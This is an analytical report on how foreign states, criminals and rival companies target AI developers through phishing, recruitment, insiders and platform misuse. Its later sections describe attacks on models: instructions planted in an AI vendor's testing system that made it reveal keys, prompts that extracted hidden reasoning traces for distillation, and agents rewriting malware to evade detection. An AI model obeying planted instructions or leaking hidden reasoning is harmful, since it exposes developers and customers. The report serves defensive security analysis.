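The distinction between a subject and an organisation matters in the clearest recent case involving AI, which is phishing by a China-aligned group that Proofpoint calls TA419. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) describes the phishing. *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026) says this was the first public report on the group. Proofpoint had traced the group's attempts to steal passwords back to at least April 2025. The targets were think tanks, defence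 contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan.

In February 2026, TA419 posed as a senior Anthropic employee and wrote to an AI policy analyst at an American think tank. The subject line was "Request for Feedback on Military Integration of Claude" (Markovic, 2026, *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts*). People were publicly debating the American military's use of Anthropic's models, so an analyst might well have expected such a request.

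From 8 July the group wrote as Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House's science and technology office, and later as Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist who also works on foreign policy. It invited people to join a fake "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or to contribute to a supposed Senate Foreign Relations Committee report on AI export controls and supply chains.

Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets at a handful of organisations, according to Reuters' *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026). Proofpoint declined to name them, but Reuters identified one as Alex Engler, a former White House official who heads a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The invitation seemed slightly off to Engler, so he asked others in the field and found that the sender was an impostor. Parker knew of two people, including Engler, who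 had received suspicious messages in her name.

The attackers sent a malicious link only to people who replied to their first email. The link led to an imitation of OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service. Clicking on a document there opened what looked like a new browser window with a sign-in form, which the attackers had drawn inside the page. Their server passed everything the victim typed to Microsoft's real servers, so the password and the one-time code from the victim's phone both worked. The attackers wanted to copy the session cookie that Microsoft issues at the end of a login, which would let them enter the victim's cloud account as if they had signed in themselves. TA419 had added a script that accepted the "Keep me signed in" prompt, which makes the stolen session last longer.

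Proofpoint recommends passkeys against this technique. A passkey works only on the genuine site, so even a fully deceived victim has nothing useful to give away. It is unclear whether any victim lost an account. InternetUA's *Шпигуни під маскою Anthropic* (2026) says that specialists had found no confirmation of a successful break-in, but this Ukrainian news item is a third-hand account of Proofpoint's findings.

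Proofpoint based its attribution on the group's malware, its internet infrastructure and its choice of targets, which matched Chinese intelligence priorities. Neither Reuters nor Mascellino reports how confident Proofpoint was, though it stated high confidence for TA415. The Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Reuters, and Beijing has long denied carrying out such operations. Because the attribution rests partly on the choice of targets, that choice should not also count as evidence of what China wants.

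The group, TA419, seems to have been more interested in American policy than in Anthropic. Proofpoint told Reuters that the targeting suggested "an intelligence interest in US policymaking rather than technology theft alone". The recipients worked on AI regulation, export controls and national strategy, whereas a group that wanted Anthropic's model weights would have had more reason to write to Anthropic's engineers. TA419 impersonated three people whom the recipients would trust, two of whom had no connection to any AI developer. It had previously spied on specialists in defence, national security, energy and foreign policy, and Proofpoint regards its work on AI as an extension of those interests.

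The word "alone" leaves some room for the other explanation, and so does the February email, which was about Anthropic's own product and the military's use of it. A think-tank analyst's mailbox may contain messages from Anthropic's policy staff, including things they would not say in public. An intelligence service could be interested in the company because of its dealings with the Pentagon, without planning to steal its model weights.

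Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability of somebody impersonating a developer's employee to an outside expert within a year is 0.3 if the developer is a priority target and 0.2 if it is not. The 0.2 is high because an intelligence service interested only in American policy has nearly as much reason to do it. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises a 10 per cent belief that the developer is a priority target to about 14 per cent. The same number of emails to the developer's own researchers would raise it to 25 per cent, using the ratio of 3 from the earlier illustration.

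Press coverage can blur this difference. Greig (2026), *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments*, reports the TA419 findings together with an unrelated campaign in Asia. The headline lists AI firms as targets, but the article describes TA419 emails sent to AI experts at universities, think tanks and law firms. A security team that logged only the headline would record an attack on AI firms that the article does not describe.

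The campaign still matters to Anthropic's security staff because some of the company's confidential information sits in other people's mailboxes, where its filters and security level don't apply. An attacker who took over an analyst's account could also use it to write to real Anthropic employees from a genuine address they knew.

### The brand as bait

Two months after the think-tank analyst received the fake request, emails claiming to come from Anthropic reached people at more than 2,000 organisations. Microsoft observed the campaign from 20 to 22 April 2026. The senders called themselves "Anthropic Teams" or "Anthropic PBC" and told recipients that their Claude accounts had broken the usage policy. An attached appeal form contained a link that led through two Claude-branded pages to a final page, which was already offline when Microsoft's analysts examined it. The analysts concluded from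 the servers and redirection code that victims had probably ended up at a Microsoft sign-in page set up to intercept their login tokens.

About 62 per cent of the targets were in the United States, 18 per cent in the United Kingdom and 9 per cent in India. By sector, 56 per cent were in information technology and 8 per cent in financial services. Their only connection to Anthropic was that they might have had a Claude account. Microsoft believes this and similar campaigns only misused well-known names and involved no compromise of the companies themselves.

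In other campaigns that Microsoft followed, attackers used the name of whichever AI product people were searching for that week. One group sent as many as 100,000 emails in a day about supposed ChatGPT payment failures, to collect credit card numbers. Another put up a fake download of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 within hours of its preview. The loader program behind it also circulated under names that imitated GPT-5.5, Claude Code and Kimi. The number of fake emails in a developer's name therefore mostly measures how popular its products are.

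The two kinds of campaign are easier to tell apart by their recipients than by their methods. TA419 and the senders of the fake appeals both hid their pages behind a Cloudflare check, and both apparently tried to capture Microsoft login sessions. TA419 drew its fake browser window with an open-source kit that criminals can also use. One campaign targeted a few AI policy experts at a handful of organisations, who are unlikely to have been picked at random. The other went to people at 2,000 organisations in several countries and industries, which suggests the senders used a mailing list.

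A developer that counts impersonations should therefore record mass campaigns separately from messages to named people. If it puts them in one graph, a single weekend of fake account warnings will hide the February email. It should also exclude mass campaigns that happen to reach its own staff from the evidence on targeting, because a researcher at an AI company who receives a fake Claude appeal has not been singled out any more than an accountant at a bank who receives one.

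### What a list of recipients leaves open

When phishing emails go to only a few well-placed people, that is good evidence that the attacker selected them, and their jobs suggest the purpose. Emails to engineers who run the training clusters suggest that the attacker wants the model weights or training methods. If the recipients are the policy team or the outside experts it talks to, the attacker is more likely interested in the company's plans and its relations with government. This can help a developer decide what to protect first, even if it doesn't know how high a priority it is for the attacker.

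The developer can learn little about its rank from the list because targeting selected people is cheap. i-Soon allegedly charged roughly $10,000 to $75,000 per inbox, so nine inboxes would cost between $90,000 and $675,000. That is below the million-dollar ceiling that RAND sets for an operation by a criminal syndicate, and far below the billion dollars that a top-priority operation may cost. A provincial office with a modest budget could order a campaign as narrow as SweetSpecter's or TA419's, and so could an agency running one as a small part of a much larger operation. The recipients would see the same emails in either case.

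Only the effort surrounding the emails can help tell these apart. If the people who ignored the ChatGPT support request had next received a conference invitation, then a message from a colleague's stolen account, and then a job offer that mentioned the same project, a small order from a provincial office would have been a poor explanation. Security staff can look for this pattern only if they keep the names of everyone an attacker has approached and check new incidents against them, though many will be tempted to close the case once the filter has blocked the email.

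Both cases also show how much a developer can miss. OpenAI's filters stopped the corporate emails, but by its own account the company learned about the campaign from somebody else. When a filter blocks an email automatically, staff may have no reason to find out who sent it. TA419's opening messages would have been even harder to catch because they contained no link or attachment for a filter to examine. People who ignored the invitation may never have known that it was an attack.

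A developer is even less likely to see an email that impersonates one of its employees to an outsider, because the message never passes through its systems. To learn of the email, the developer depends on the recipient becoming suspicious and checking with the real person, as Engler did with others in his field, or on a security company passing on what it finds. TA419 had been active for about a year and a half when the first public report on it appeared, nearly eight months after the email in the Anthropic employee's name.

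## Recruitment, false job applicants and suspected insiders

A foreign intelligence service can pay an engineer for access instead of stealing the engineer's password. Recruitment leaves less evidence than phishing because most of it happens in private conversations and on personal phones, where the company's filters can't record it. The company usually learns of it only when an employee reports an odd offer, a job applicant's identity turns out to be false, or the police arrest someone.

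### How a recruitment approach unfolds

In a 2026 video summarised by the law firm Steptoe, Roman Rozhavsky, an assistant director in the FBI's counterintelligence division, said that foreign intelligence officers and their proxies now do much of their recruiting online. They set up a fake consulting company, use AI to invent its employees, and offer a specialist paid work. The early tasks are harmless, such as writing a research paper or a policy analysis. Later the client asks for classified data or confidential information from the specialist's employer. AI also lets recruiters write flawless English, so clumsy messages no longer give them away.

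A foreign intelligence service first has to find a specialist who has access to what it wants and might accept an offer. As with phishing, it can do so from public sources without contacting anyone. Harmless paid tasks then get the specialist used to taking money, show the recruiter how much he or she is willing to say, and leave a record of payments that the specialist may later want to hide.

| Step | What the employee can notice | What the employer can notice | A common innocent explanation |
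|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting | Connection requests from strangers | Usually nothing | Recruiters and salespeople look for the same people |
| Offer | High pay from a firm with no traceable clients | Several colleagues report the same firm | Some firms pay specialists to brief investors |
| Small paid tasks | Questions that drift from public research to internal work | An outside job that the employee has not declared | Ordinary consulting |
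| Request for protected material | A direct request for documents or unpublished results | Unusual copying of files, or odd badge records | An employee plans to join a rival |

The later steps in a recruitment are better evidence of espionage, but the developer is less likely to hear about them. An employee who receives a strange offer loses nothing by forwarding it to the security team, but one who has already taken three payments may fear dismissal. Security staff therefore hear mostly about the early steps, when innocent explanations are most common.

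Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of someone reporting an offer from an untraceable consultancy in a given quarter is 80 per cent if the developer is a priority target and 60 per cent if it is not. Such a report would raise a 10 per cent belief that the developer is a priority target to only 13 per cent. A request for results from a named, unreleased project is much rarer. If the chances of someone reporting one are 20 per cent and 4 per cent, a report would raise the same 10 per cent belief to 36 per cent. A rival company might also ask for those results, so staff need to find out who is paying.

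Some recruiters skip most of these steps. Scripps News' *DOJ charges former Twitter employees of spying* describes the case of Ahmad Abouammo, who managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East. Prosecutors alleged that he began working for Saudi Arabia in 2014, a week after meeting a Saudi official in London. He looked up users' private data and received $100,000 in wire transfers and a watch worth about $20,000. A jury later convicted him on six counts, including acting as an unregistered foreign agent, according to SAN's *Former Twitter worker found guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia*. The Saudis wanted information about their critics and had little use for Twitter's technology.

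A recruiter can also approach someone through their private life, as American officials reportedly suspect happened in the "Nvidia affair" of November 2026. ChinaTechNews' timeline *AI and spies* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a Chinese spy plot had targeted Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip company Nvidia. American intelligence officials believed that a Chinese executive linked to a data centre company had passed information to Beijing. Huang acknowledged an extramarital affair and resigned, and China's foreign ministry called the spying allegations baseless. Global News' *Nvidia's CEO is facing a suspected spy affair scandal* (2026) notes that he had also pressed President Trump to ease restrictions on chip exports. A foreign service would therefore have had reasons to get close to him besides stealing designs. Nvidia makes the chips on which developers train models,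 so the affair is at most indirect evidence about the developers. But it shows why a log of suspicious emails and job offers can miss some approaches.

### What the defence industry counts

American defence companies collect such signs more systematically. Federal rules require facilities cleared to handle classified information to report suspicious contacts to the government. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) reviews the reports and publishes a summary. DCSA's *Targeting U.S. Technologies* estimates that the duty applied to 12,550 facilities in the 2021 fiscal year. Those facilities sent nearly 24,000 reports that year, according to HSToday, or about two each. The agency judged that thousands of these probably involved a foreign attempt to obtain protected information or compromise an employee.

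For another year, a DCSA official gave a total of more than 32,000 reports and said the agency considered 3,000 to 4,000 of them serious. DVIDS, the American military's news service, reported those figures and put the number of facilities at 13,000. About one report in ten was therefore serious, and a facility reported a serious contact every three or four years on average.

AI developers have no base rate of their own for such approaches, and they can't use the defence industry's without adjusting it. A leading developer has thousands of employees, many of whom publish under their own names, while a cleared defence facility may be a workshop with thirty employees. The developer would therefore expect more approaches even if no government had singled it out.

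In the agency's latest report, announced in January 2026 (DCSA, 2026), résumés sent to cleared companies made up 28 per cent of reported attempts. Paid consultations and other approaches to experts made up 21 per cent, and misuse of business relationships, such as partnerships and supply contracts, made up 16 per cent. Email was the most common channel, at 32 per cent of incidents. Aeronautic systems and software were among the technologies that foreign collectors sought most. Entities from East Asia and the Pacific accounted for 43 per cent of incidents, but that region includes American allies as well as China.

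DCSA interprets the figures as a shift from purely technical attacks towards approaches to people. The figures may also partly reflect which approaches are easy to report. Résumés arrive in writing and are reviewed by staff as part of their job, whereas a conversation in a hotel bar is counted only if the employee recognises it as suspicious and admits to it. The percentages also do not show whether the number of attempts rose. Résumés could make up a larger share of reports even if foreign services sent fewer of them, as long as other kinds of report fell faster.

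A similar series for AI developers would help most by letting each company compare itself with the others. Suppose five developers counted the serious contacts per thousand employees in one year and got 3, 3, 4, 3 and 12. The fifth would have good reason to think that somebody had singled it out. If all five had risen from 3 to 12 together, the more likely explanations would be new foreign interest in AI generally, or training that had taught employees to report more.

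The series would be even more informative if it recorded what each stranger asked about and whether they came back after a refusal. Developers could separate questions about model weights from questions about training methods or company plans, much as DCSA sorts attempts by technology. Even a complete series would leave out the offers that employees accepted, which do the most damage.

The federal reporting duty applies only to facilities with a security clearance, so it does not cover a developer that does no classified work. Voluntary reports would need common definitions, because otherwise a company that logs every unsolicited résumé would appear to be targeted far more often than one that logs only proven frauds.

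### Applicants under false names

In the filing for its 2026 share offering, Anthropic wrote that it had been and expected to remain a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities". *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes this passage and reports that the filing also warns of state-backed actors and competitors pressuring staff after they join. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for such risks.

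Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of when they offer shares, so the document's warning about pressure on staff may be a precaution. The sentence about false identities is stronger evidence, because it also describes something that has already happened. But it doesn't give the number of applicants, name a country or specify the jobs they sought.

Many of the applicants may have wanted only a salary. Rozhavsky describes people abroad who get remote jobs at American companies under stolen identities, with accomplices in the United States who provide computers or network connections to hide the workers' location. American authorities have traced the best-known such scheme to North Korea, which uses it largely to earn foreign currency. AI developers pay exceptionally well, so they would attract these applicants even if no intelligence service were interested in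 their models.

Fraud to collect a salary is a weaker explanation when an applicant passes over better-paid openings to apply to the team that guards the model weights, or when a rejected applicant reapplies to that team under a new name. A developer can check its hiring records for both patterns if it keeps records of rejected applicants.

A false applicant's motive matters less once the company has hired them, because someone who wanted only a salary can still copy files and sell them later. A developer may therefore need better identity checks even if false applicants are only weak evidence that it is a priority target.

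### A conviction without a known order

The clearest case of an insider at an AI company is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who worked at Google as a software engineer under his own name. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024 with four counts of trade secret theft and later expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. Early in 2026, a San Francisco jury found him guilty on all fourteen, in what Steptoe calls the Justice Department's first conviction for stealing confidential AI technology for the benefit of a foreign adversary.

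Ding took documents about the chips, servers and software that Google uses to train large models, but not model weights. He began uploading the documents to a personal account in 2022. While still at Google, he discussed a senior post at one Chinese start-up and founded another. According to the original indictment, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China, which made it look as if he was at work.

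To convict Ding of economic espionage, prosecutors had to prove that he intended or knew that his thefts would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Their evidence included his application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote of helping China reach an international level in computing infrastructure. The law does not require a government to have requested the theft, and the prosecution's case centred on Ding's own business plans.

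The verdict is therefore strong evidence that an employee wanted to help a foreign state, but weak evidence that the state had ordered anyone to target Google. Talent programmes reward people who bring useful knowledge to China, so the government can get some of what it wants without choosing a company or a recruit. The copied files could look the same to Google whether an intelligence officer had requested them or an ambitious engineer had decided to take them. A theft directed by the state would leave other traces, such as a list of questions, payments tied to particular documents, or an attempt to recruit a replacement after the arrest.

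### The recorder at OpenAI

Investigators have even less evidence to work with when they don't know what the insider meant to do with the information. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder in a San Francisco conference room, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes a criminal complaint alleging that an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, put it there. Cameras had recorded him about six times that month near the room, which he had no authority to enter. OpenAI then installed a camera inside, which filmed him coming in and checking behind the television.

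The FBI arrested Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. The charge remains unproven. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

The cheap equipment and alleged carelessness look like an amateur's work, but a foreign service may use amateurs, so they don't settle whether Alfozan was working for one. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) identifies the recorder as a circuit board that sells for $13.99, though encryption on its memory card kept OpenAI's security staff from reading the contents. Prosecutors say that someone using an account linked to Alfozan's wife asked a chatbot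 about continuous recording and live listening, and that Alfozan left a bag containing his wallet and a second recorder in a printer room.

Prosecutors have alleged that Alfozan had contacts with people connected to the Saudi state. Their 18 October filing describes frequent WhatsApp messages during 2025 and 2026 between him and an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family. *OpenAI窃听案* (2026), an account of CNBC's reporting by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says the royal tried several times to recruit him for a Saudi AI initiative and asked when he would leave OpenAI. Alfozan replied that he would stay until his shares vested. According to the same account, prosecutors did not allege in the filing that the royal had told him to plant the recorder or steal information.

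The last known contact was on 5 October, the day Alfozan allegedly looked behind the television. The coincidence means little if the two men wrote to each other often. (They may also have discussed nothing but the job.)

Other alleged contacts came after the arrest. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), summarising WIRED's reporting, reports that the Saudi consulate offered to work with a bail bonds firm to help fund the engineer's release. Prosecutors also allege that a Saudi military official bought the business-class tickets on which the engineer's wife and infant son left the country, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). Consulates often help arrested citizens. The official's purchase is more unusual, but it came after the alleged recording, so it is weak evidence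 about who wanted the recording made.

Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) quotes prosecutors as arguing that Alfozan's conduct was criminal whether he wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. They called the matter a national security concern and said more serious charges might follow.

On 24 November Judge Alex Tse, who had earlier ordered Alfozan held as a flight risk, agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) quotes the judge as saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted to finding no new evidence of trade secret theft or of work as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume the investigation was complete, according to Bot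 Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

So prosecutors have alleged ties to the Saudi state but not that it directed the recording. By contrast, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged* records that prosecutors charged the defendants in the Twitter case with acting as illegal agents of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors described a meeting with an official, followed by searches of user data and payments. Comparable evidence against Alfozan would be a payment made before the recording or a message requesting it. The job offers are much weaker evidence, since a government building an AI industry would try to hire an OpenAI engineer whether or not it also wanted to spy on OpenAI.

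Proof of Saudi direction would show that a government wanted to listen to OpenAI's executives. The company would have to search its meeting rooms and control who enters them, which has little to do with isolating the servers that hold its model weights. So even proof would not by itself justify SL5 at OpenAI, because RAND designed that level to defend against the top-priority operations of the few most capable states.

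### Surveillance of Palantir's staff

In a case from November 2026, American prosecutors allege that Russia directed the suspect. They charged Igor Andreevich D'iu, a 25-year-old Russian, with acting as an unregistered agent of Russia, conspiring to do so, interstate stalking and identity document fraud. The charges are unproven. The indictment does not name the target company, but Meduza's *U.S. charges 25-year-old Russian with spying on Palantir employees* (2026) reports that Reuters and BBC News Russian identified it as Palantir. Palantir makes data analysis software that the Pentagon and Ukraine use, but it does not develop the most capable AI models.

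*Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026) reports the investigators' account of the case. Russian handlers recruited D'iu through Telegram and paid him $15,000 in cash on three occasions. They sent him profiles of employees, including one executive, with home addresses, relatives, career histories and notes on their strengths and weaknesses. He knocked on doors dressed as a food delivery driver to check who lived there. He photographed employees' laptop screens in cafés near the Palo Alto office, and he carried Wi-Fi equipment that his handlers could operate remotely to collect data from employees nearby. The court papers do not show whether they obtained any data.

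Police became involved after D'iu followed a woman nearly thirty miles from Palantir's office and she called the emergency services. The company's security footage showed his rented car outside the office on earlier days and possibly two more attempts to follow staff. On his handlers' orders, D'iu then changed cars, bought a new SIM card and left California. He came back several weeks later.

If the allegations are true, the Palantir case is better evidence of sustained interest in one company than anything prosecutors have described at OpenAI. The handlers allegedly combined physical surveillance with electronic collection, prepared files that were useful only against Palantir, and sent their agent back after the police had questioned him. A service that would have accepted any American technology company as a target would have had little reason to risk sending him back.

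The alleged payments total $45,000, though, well below RAND's million-dollar ceiling for a criminal syndicate's operation. The handlers' research and the forged documents would add to the cost, but the FBI sees the case as an example of Russia's growing use of criminals and other "disposable agents". A service that can replace its agents cheaply can afford to persist against routine targets as well as priority ones.

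D'iu told investigators his handlers had said the company was a target because it was helping Ukraine fight Russia. Handlers may tell a recruit whatever will motivate him, so this is weaker evidence of motive than an internal Russian order would be. But it fits the work he allegedly did. Home addresses and family details are useful for intimidating, harming or recruiting employees, none of which requires stealing Palantir's software. The laptop photographs and Wi-Fi equipment suggest the handlers wanted information as well.

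An AI developer that supplies a country at war could face the same kind of attention from that country's enemy, even if its models were no better than those the enemy could download. Its employees would need protection at home and while travelling. A developer that judged its risk only by the value of its model weights would overlook this threat.

### Coxon's estimate and the problem of nationality

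In October 2026, the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon said he was 90 per cent sure that Chinese spies were working at OpenAI and Anthropic. Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian newspaper, reports the estimate alongside his claim that China can hack American AI companies and steal their technology. That capability would make infiltration possible, but it is not evidence that either company employs a spy.

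Coxon had attracted wide attention in September by resigning with a warning that AI could wipe out humanity. *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* (Pearl, 2026) describes him as a 27-year-old AI researcher who left before his shares vested. A researcher may hear about suspicious colleagues but doesn't normally see internal investigation files. His 90 per cent figure is best treated as an informed outsider's guess until someone supplies an incident that others can check.

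The number is less startling than it sounds, because it refers to whole companies. Suppose that a developer has 5,000 employees and that each independently has a 1 in 2,000 chance of secretly working for China. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1999/2000)^5000 ≈ 92 per cent.

Coxon could therefore be right even if 1,999 out of every 2,000 employees were innocent. A developer that doubled its staff would also be more likely to employ a spy, even if China's interest in it stayed the same. And a single spy might be a routine source, or someone like Ding who acted on his own initiative. The estimate is therefore weak evidence about whether either company is a priority target.

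After the arrest at OpenAI, some commentators extended their suspicion from the suspect to foreign nationals in general. The summary of *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?* (Sexton, 2026), a post on a conservative opinion site, referred to the discovery of a "spy" at OpenAI, though prosecutors had not charged anyone with spying.

There is a serious argument for such suspicion. A government can threaten relatives who live under its control, appeal to an employee's patriotism, or offer a career at home, as the Saudi royal allegedly did. These pressures work better on people with ties to the country. A developer has to judge how much it can learn from an employee's citizenship that it couldn't learn from their conduct.

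Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 of the 5,000 employees are Chinese citizens and that each is five times as likely to be a spy as any other employee. If the company still has an average of 2.5 spies, the chance of being one is 1 in 720 for a Chinese citizen and 1 in 3,600 for anyone else. A security team that investigated only the Chinese citizens would investigate nearly a thousand innocent people and, on average, miss four out of every nine spies. Abouammo, the Twitter manager whom a jury convicted of working for Saudi Arabia, was an American citizen.

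Conduct is a far better indicator of a suspected insider than citizenship. Unauthorised visits to a room, undeclared work for a foreign company, and large uploads to a personal account are rare among employees of every nationality. Investigators can also check whether they happened, and the employee can explain them. In both the Google and OpenAI cases, the allegations concern what the men did. Screening by citizenship would also have flagged many colleagues who did no such thing.

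Employees' nationality is even weaker evidence that the developer has become a priority target. A company with 1,000 Chinese employees would have them whether or not Beijing had made it a priority, so their number has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Treating nationality as a warning sign could also deprive the company of better evidence. Chinese employees may be among the first people a Chinese service approaches, and they have little reason to report a strange consulting offer if they expect the security team to start by investigating them.

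## State-linked accounts and large-scale copying on developers' own platforms

An AI developer relies on other people to report much of the phishing and nearly all of the recruitment aimed at it, but it has its own records of how people use products such as ChatGPT or Claude. Since 2024, developers have published cases in which users turned out to be foreign hackers or rival companies.

Threat reports often cover three kinds of case together: state hackers using a model against other victims, attackers using it against the company that made it, and companies copying its abilities by *distillation* (training one model on the outputs of another). Only an attack on the developer shows directly that somebody is targeting it, and few examples have been published.

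### What a developer can see of its users

An account has an email address and usually a phone number and a payment method. Each request adds a network address, a time, the text of the prompt and some *metadata* (technical details sent with the text). The developer's staff can use these records to find linked accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes accounts that shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, which suggested that one operator was spreading its work among them.

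Some patterns show up only across many accounts. A single request for a careful data analysis with complete reasoning looks like ordinary office work, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all drawing on the same narrow ability, can suggest an attempt to copy that ability.

Users who want to hide can make most of these clues unreliable. Many buy access through *proxy services*, resellers that forward requests through accounts they control. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed unrelated customers' requests together. Other users steal API keys, the secret codes that let a customer's software use its paid account, so the activity appears under the victim's name. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a lone French-speaking activist who ran a hacking campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys.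 Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that the leading companies' monitoring has had "mixed success" and that they have to weigh it against keeping their products easy to use.

Grouping accounts can show that they have one operator, but to identify that operator, investigators have to match the accounts with something they know from elsewhere. OpenAI connected a cluster of ChatGPT accounts to SweetSpecter because they shared infrastructure with the phishing emails sent to OpenAI staff. Anthropic connected other accounts to Midnight Blizzard, a Russia-based hacking group, because one operator spoke Russian and the activity was consistent with public reporting on the group. This evidence is weaker, since hackers can imitate another group's methods more easily than they can share its servers by accident.

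### States that use the model as a tool

In February 2024 OpenAI, working with Microsoft, closed accounts belonging to five state-affiliated groups, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. Most of their requests were modest. One of the Chinese groups translated technical papers and looked up public information about intelligence agencies. The North Korean group searched for experts and organisations working on defence in the Asia-Pacific region, and the Russian group studied satellite communications and radar imaging.

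By September 2026, hackers were delegating far more of their work to AI. The Russian operators in Anthropic's report used AI agents to check whether security products detected their malware and to rewrite it until it went undetected. They targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system.

The difference between the two reports shows how much better the models had become, but it is hardly evidence that the developers themselves had become priority targets. A government's hackers will use a good model whether or not anyone has ordered them to steal it. The Russian group used Claude to reach Ukrainian ministries and drone makers, much as TA415 used Microsoft's Visual Studio Code to reach its own targets.

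Some of these groups have only a loose connection to a state. Anthropic describes an espionage operation by Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha and targeted about fifty organisations. Two were undergraduates, and one was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. Their AI agents gathered foreign military documents and scanned foreign government networks, which fits a state's interests, but the operators concentrated their hands-on intrusions on victims inside China. Anthropic does not name an agency that might have directed them.

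State users may not know they are using a developer's model. Anthropic found that the Chinese AI company Moonshot had silently forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and passed off the replies as those of its own model, Kimi. One customer, whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, asked what appeared to be Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of a single person. DeepSeek, another Chinese AI company, also relayed requests from someone working with a Russian defence agency's data. A count of state-linked requests to Claude would include both users' requests, though neither user had shown any interest in Anthropic.

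So a developer that finds state hackers among its users should barely change its estimate of its own priority. But the records of their activity give foreign services a new reason to target the company. The logs of the Russian operation showed its targets, tools and methods of avoiding detection. A service whose operators lose their accounts will want to know what the developer read and which governments it told. The developer should include this reason in its starting estimate, as it would the release of a leading model. It is also a reason to protect the misuse investigators' files, which a security plan built around the model weights might overlook.

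### Accounts used against the developer

SweetSpecter attacked OpenAI and used ChatGPT during the same period. OpenAI lists a dozen examples of the group's requests, which included help with known software flaws, exploiting a prominent car manufacturer's infrastructure, and finding themes that would interest government employees. The group also asked for variations on a job recruitment message that it could have sent to anybody.

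None of the listed requests concerns OpenAI's own staff or systems. Only the phishing shows that the group targeted the company. If anything, the accounts make it slightly less likely that OpenAI was a priority, because the people behind them were also busy with a car manufacturer and government departments.

A criminal made a far more determined attempt on a developer. Anthropic tracks this Russian speaker as GTG-50020. They used to break into hotel booking and financial technology companies and demand money, then turned to the AI industry. They planted malicious instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system, which then revealed the passwords and keys it held. From the same infrastructure, they attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Their stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model. They tried more than a dozen routes to it, and all of them failed. The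 stolen keys came from Anthropic's customers rather than from Anthropic.

As far as Anthropic could tell, the person behind all this persistent activity wanted money. Staff who saw only the attempts on the unreleased model could easily have blamed a foreign intelligence service. Staff should therefore allow for a fair chance that criminals will make such attempts, because access to an unreleased model would be valuable to sell.

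The published cases show little sign of accounts being used to research the developer's own people or networks. OpenAI's 2024 description of the five state groups doesn't mention it, and neither do Anthropic's descriptions of the Russian operators and the Changsha group. The closest case is an AI lab that researched the product's defences, which doesn't require knowing who guards the model's weights. The lab sent Claude more than twelve thousand test requests, each with a different technique for making it reveal its reasoning, then used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

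Finding no such accounts is only slightly reassuring. An intelligence officer who wanted a list of OpenAI's data centre engineers would be careless to ask ChatGPT for it, since OpenAI might read the request. A freely downloadable model running on the intelligence service's own computers could do the same work unseen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has a 5 per cent chance of catching such an account in a year if it is a priority target and a 1 per cent chance if it is not. Catching one would raise the estimated probability that the developer is a priority target from 10 per cent to 36 per cent, while a year without one would lower it only to 9.6 per cent.

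### How companies copy a model through its answers

In distillation, a strong "teacher" model answers many prompts, and engineers train a weaker "student" model to give similar answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when somebody does it covertly, without permission and on an industrial scale.

The most valuable material is the model's *reasoning trace*, the working it produces before its final answer, because a student model can learn from it how to approach other problems. Developers therefore try to hide it. Anthropic says that operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba added the same instruction to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning as part of the answer. Moonshot used a different method. Anthropic's programming interface gives customers a coded reference to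 the hidden reasoning instead of the text, and Moonshot saved this reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full text.

Distillers can also have the teacher model grade answers, as Claude did against a set of criteria in the campaign attributed to DeepSeek in February 2026. A student model can then improve by trying different answers and learning from the grades.

Anthropic measures these campaigns in *exchanges*, each consisting of a request and its response. In February it reported that three Chinese companies had generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it wrote to American senators about Alibaba, and its September report covered more companies and included much larger numbers.

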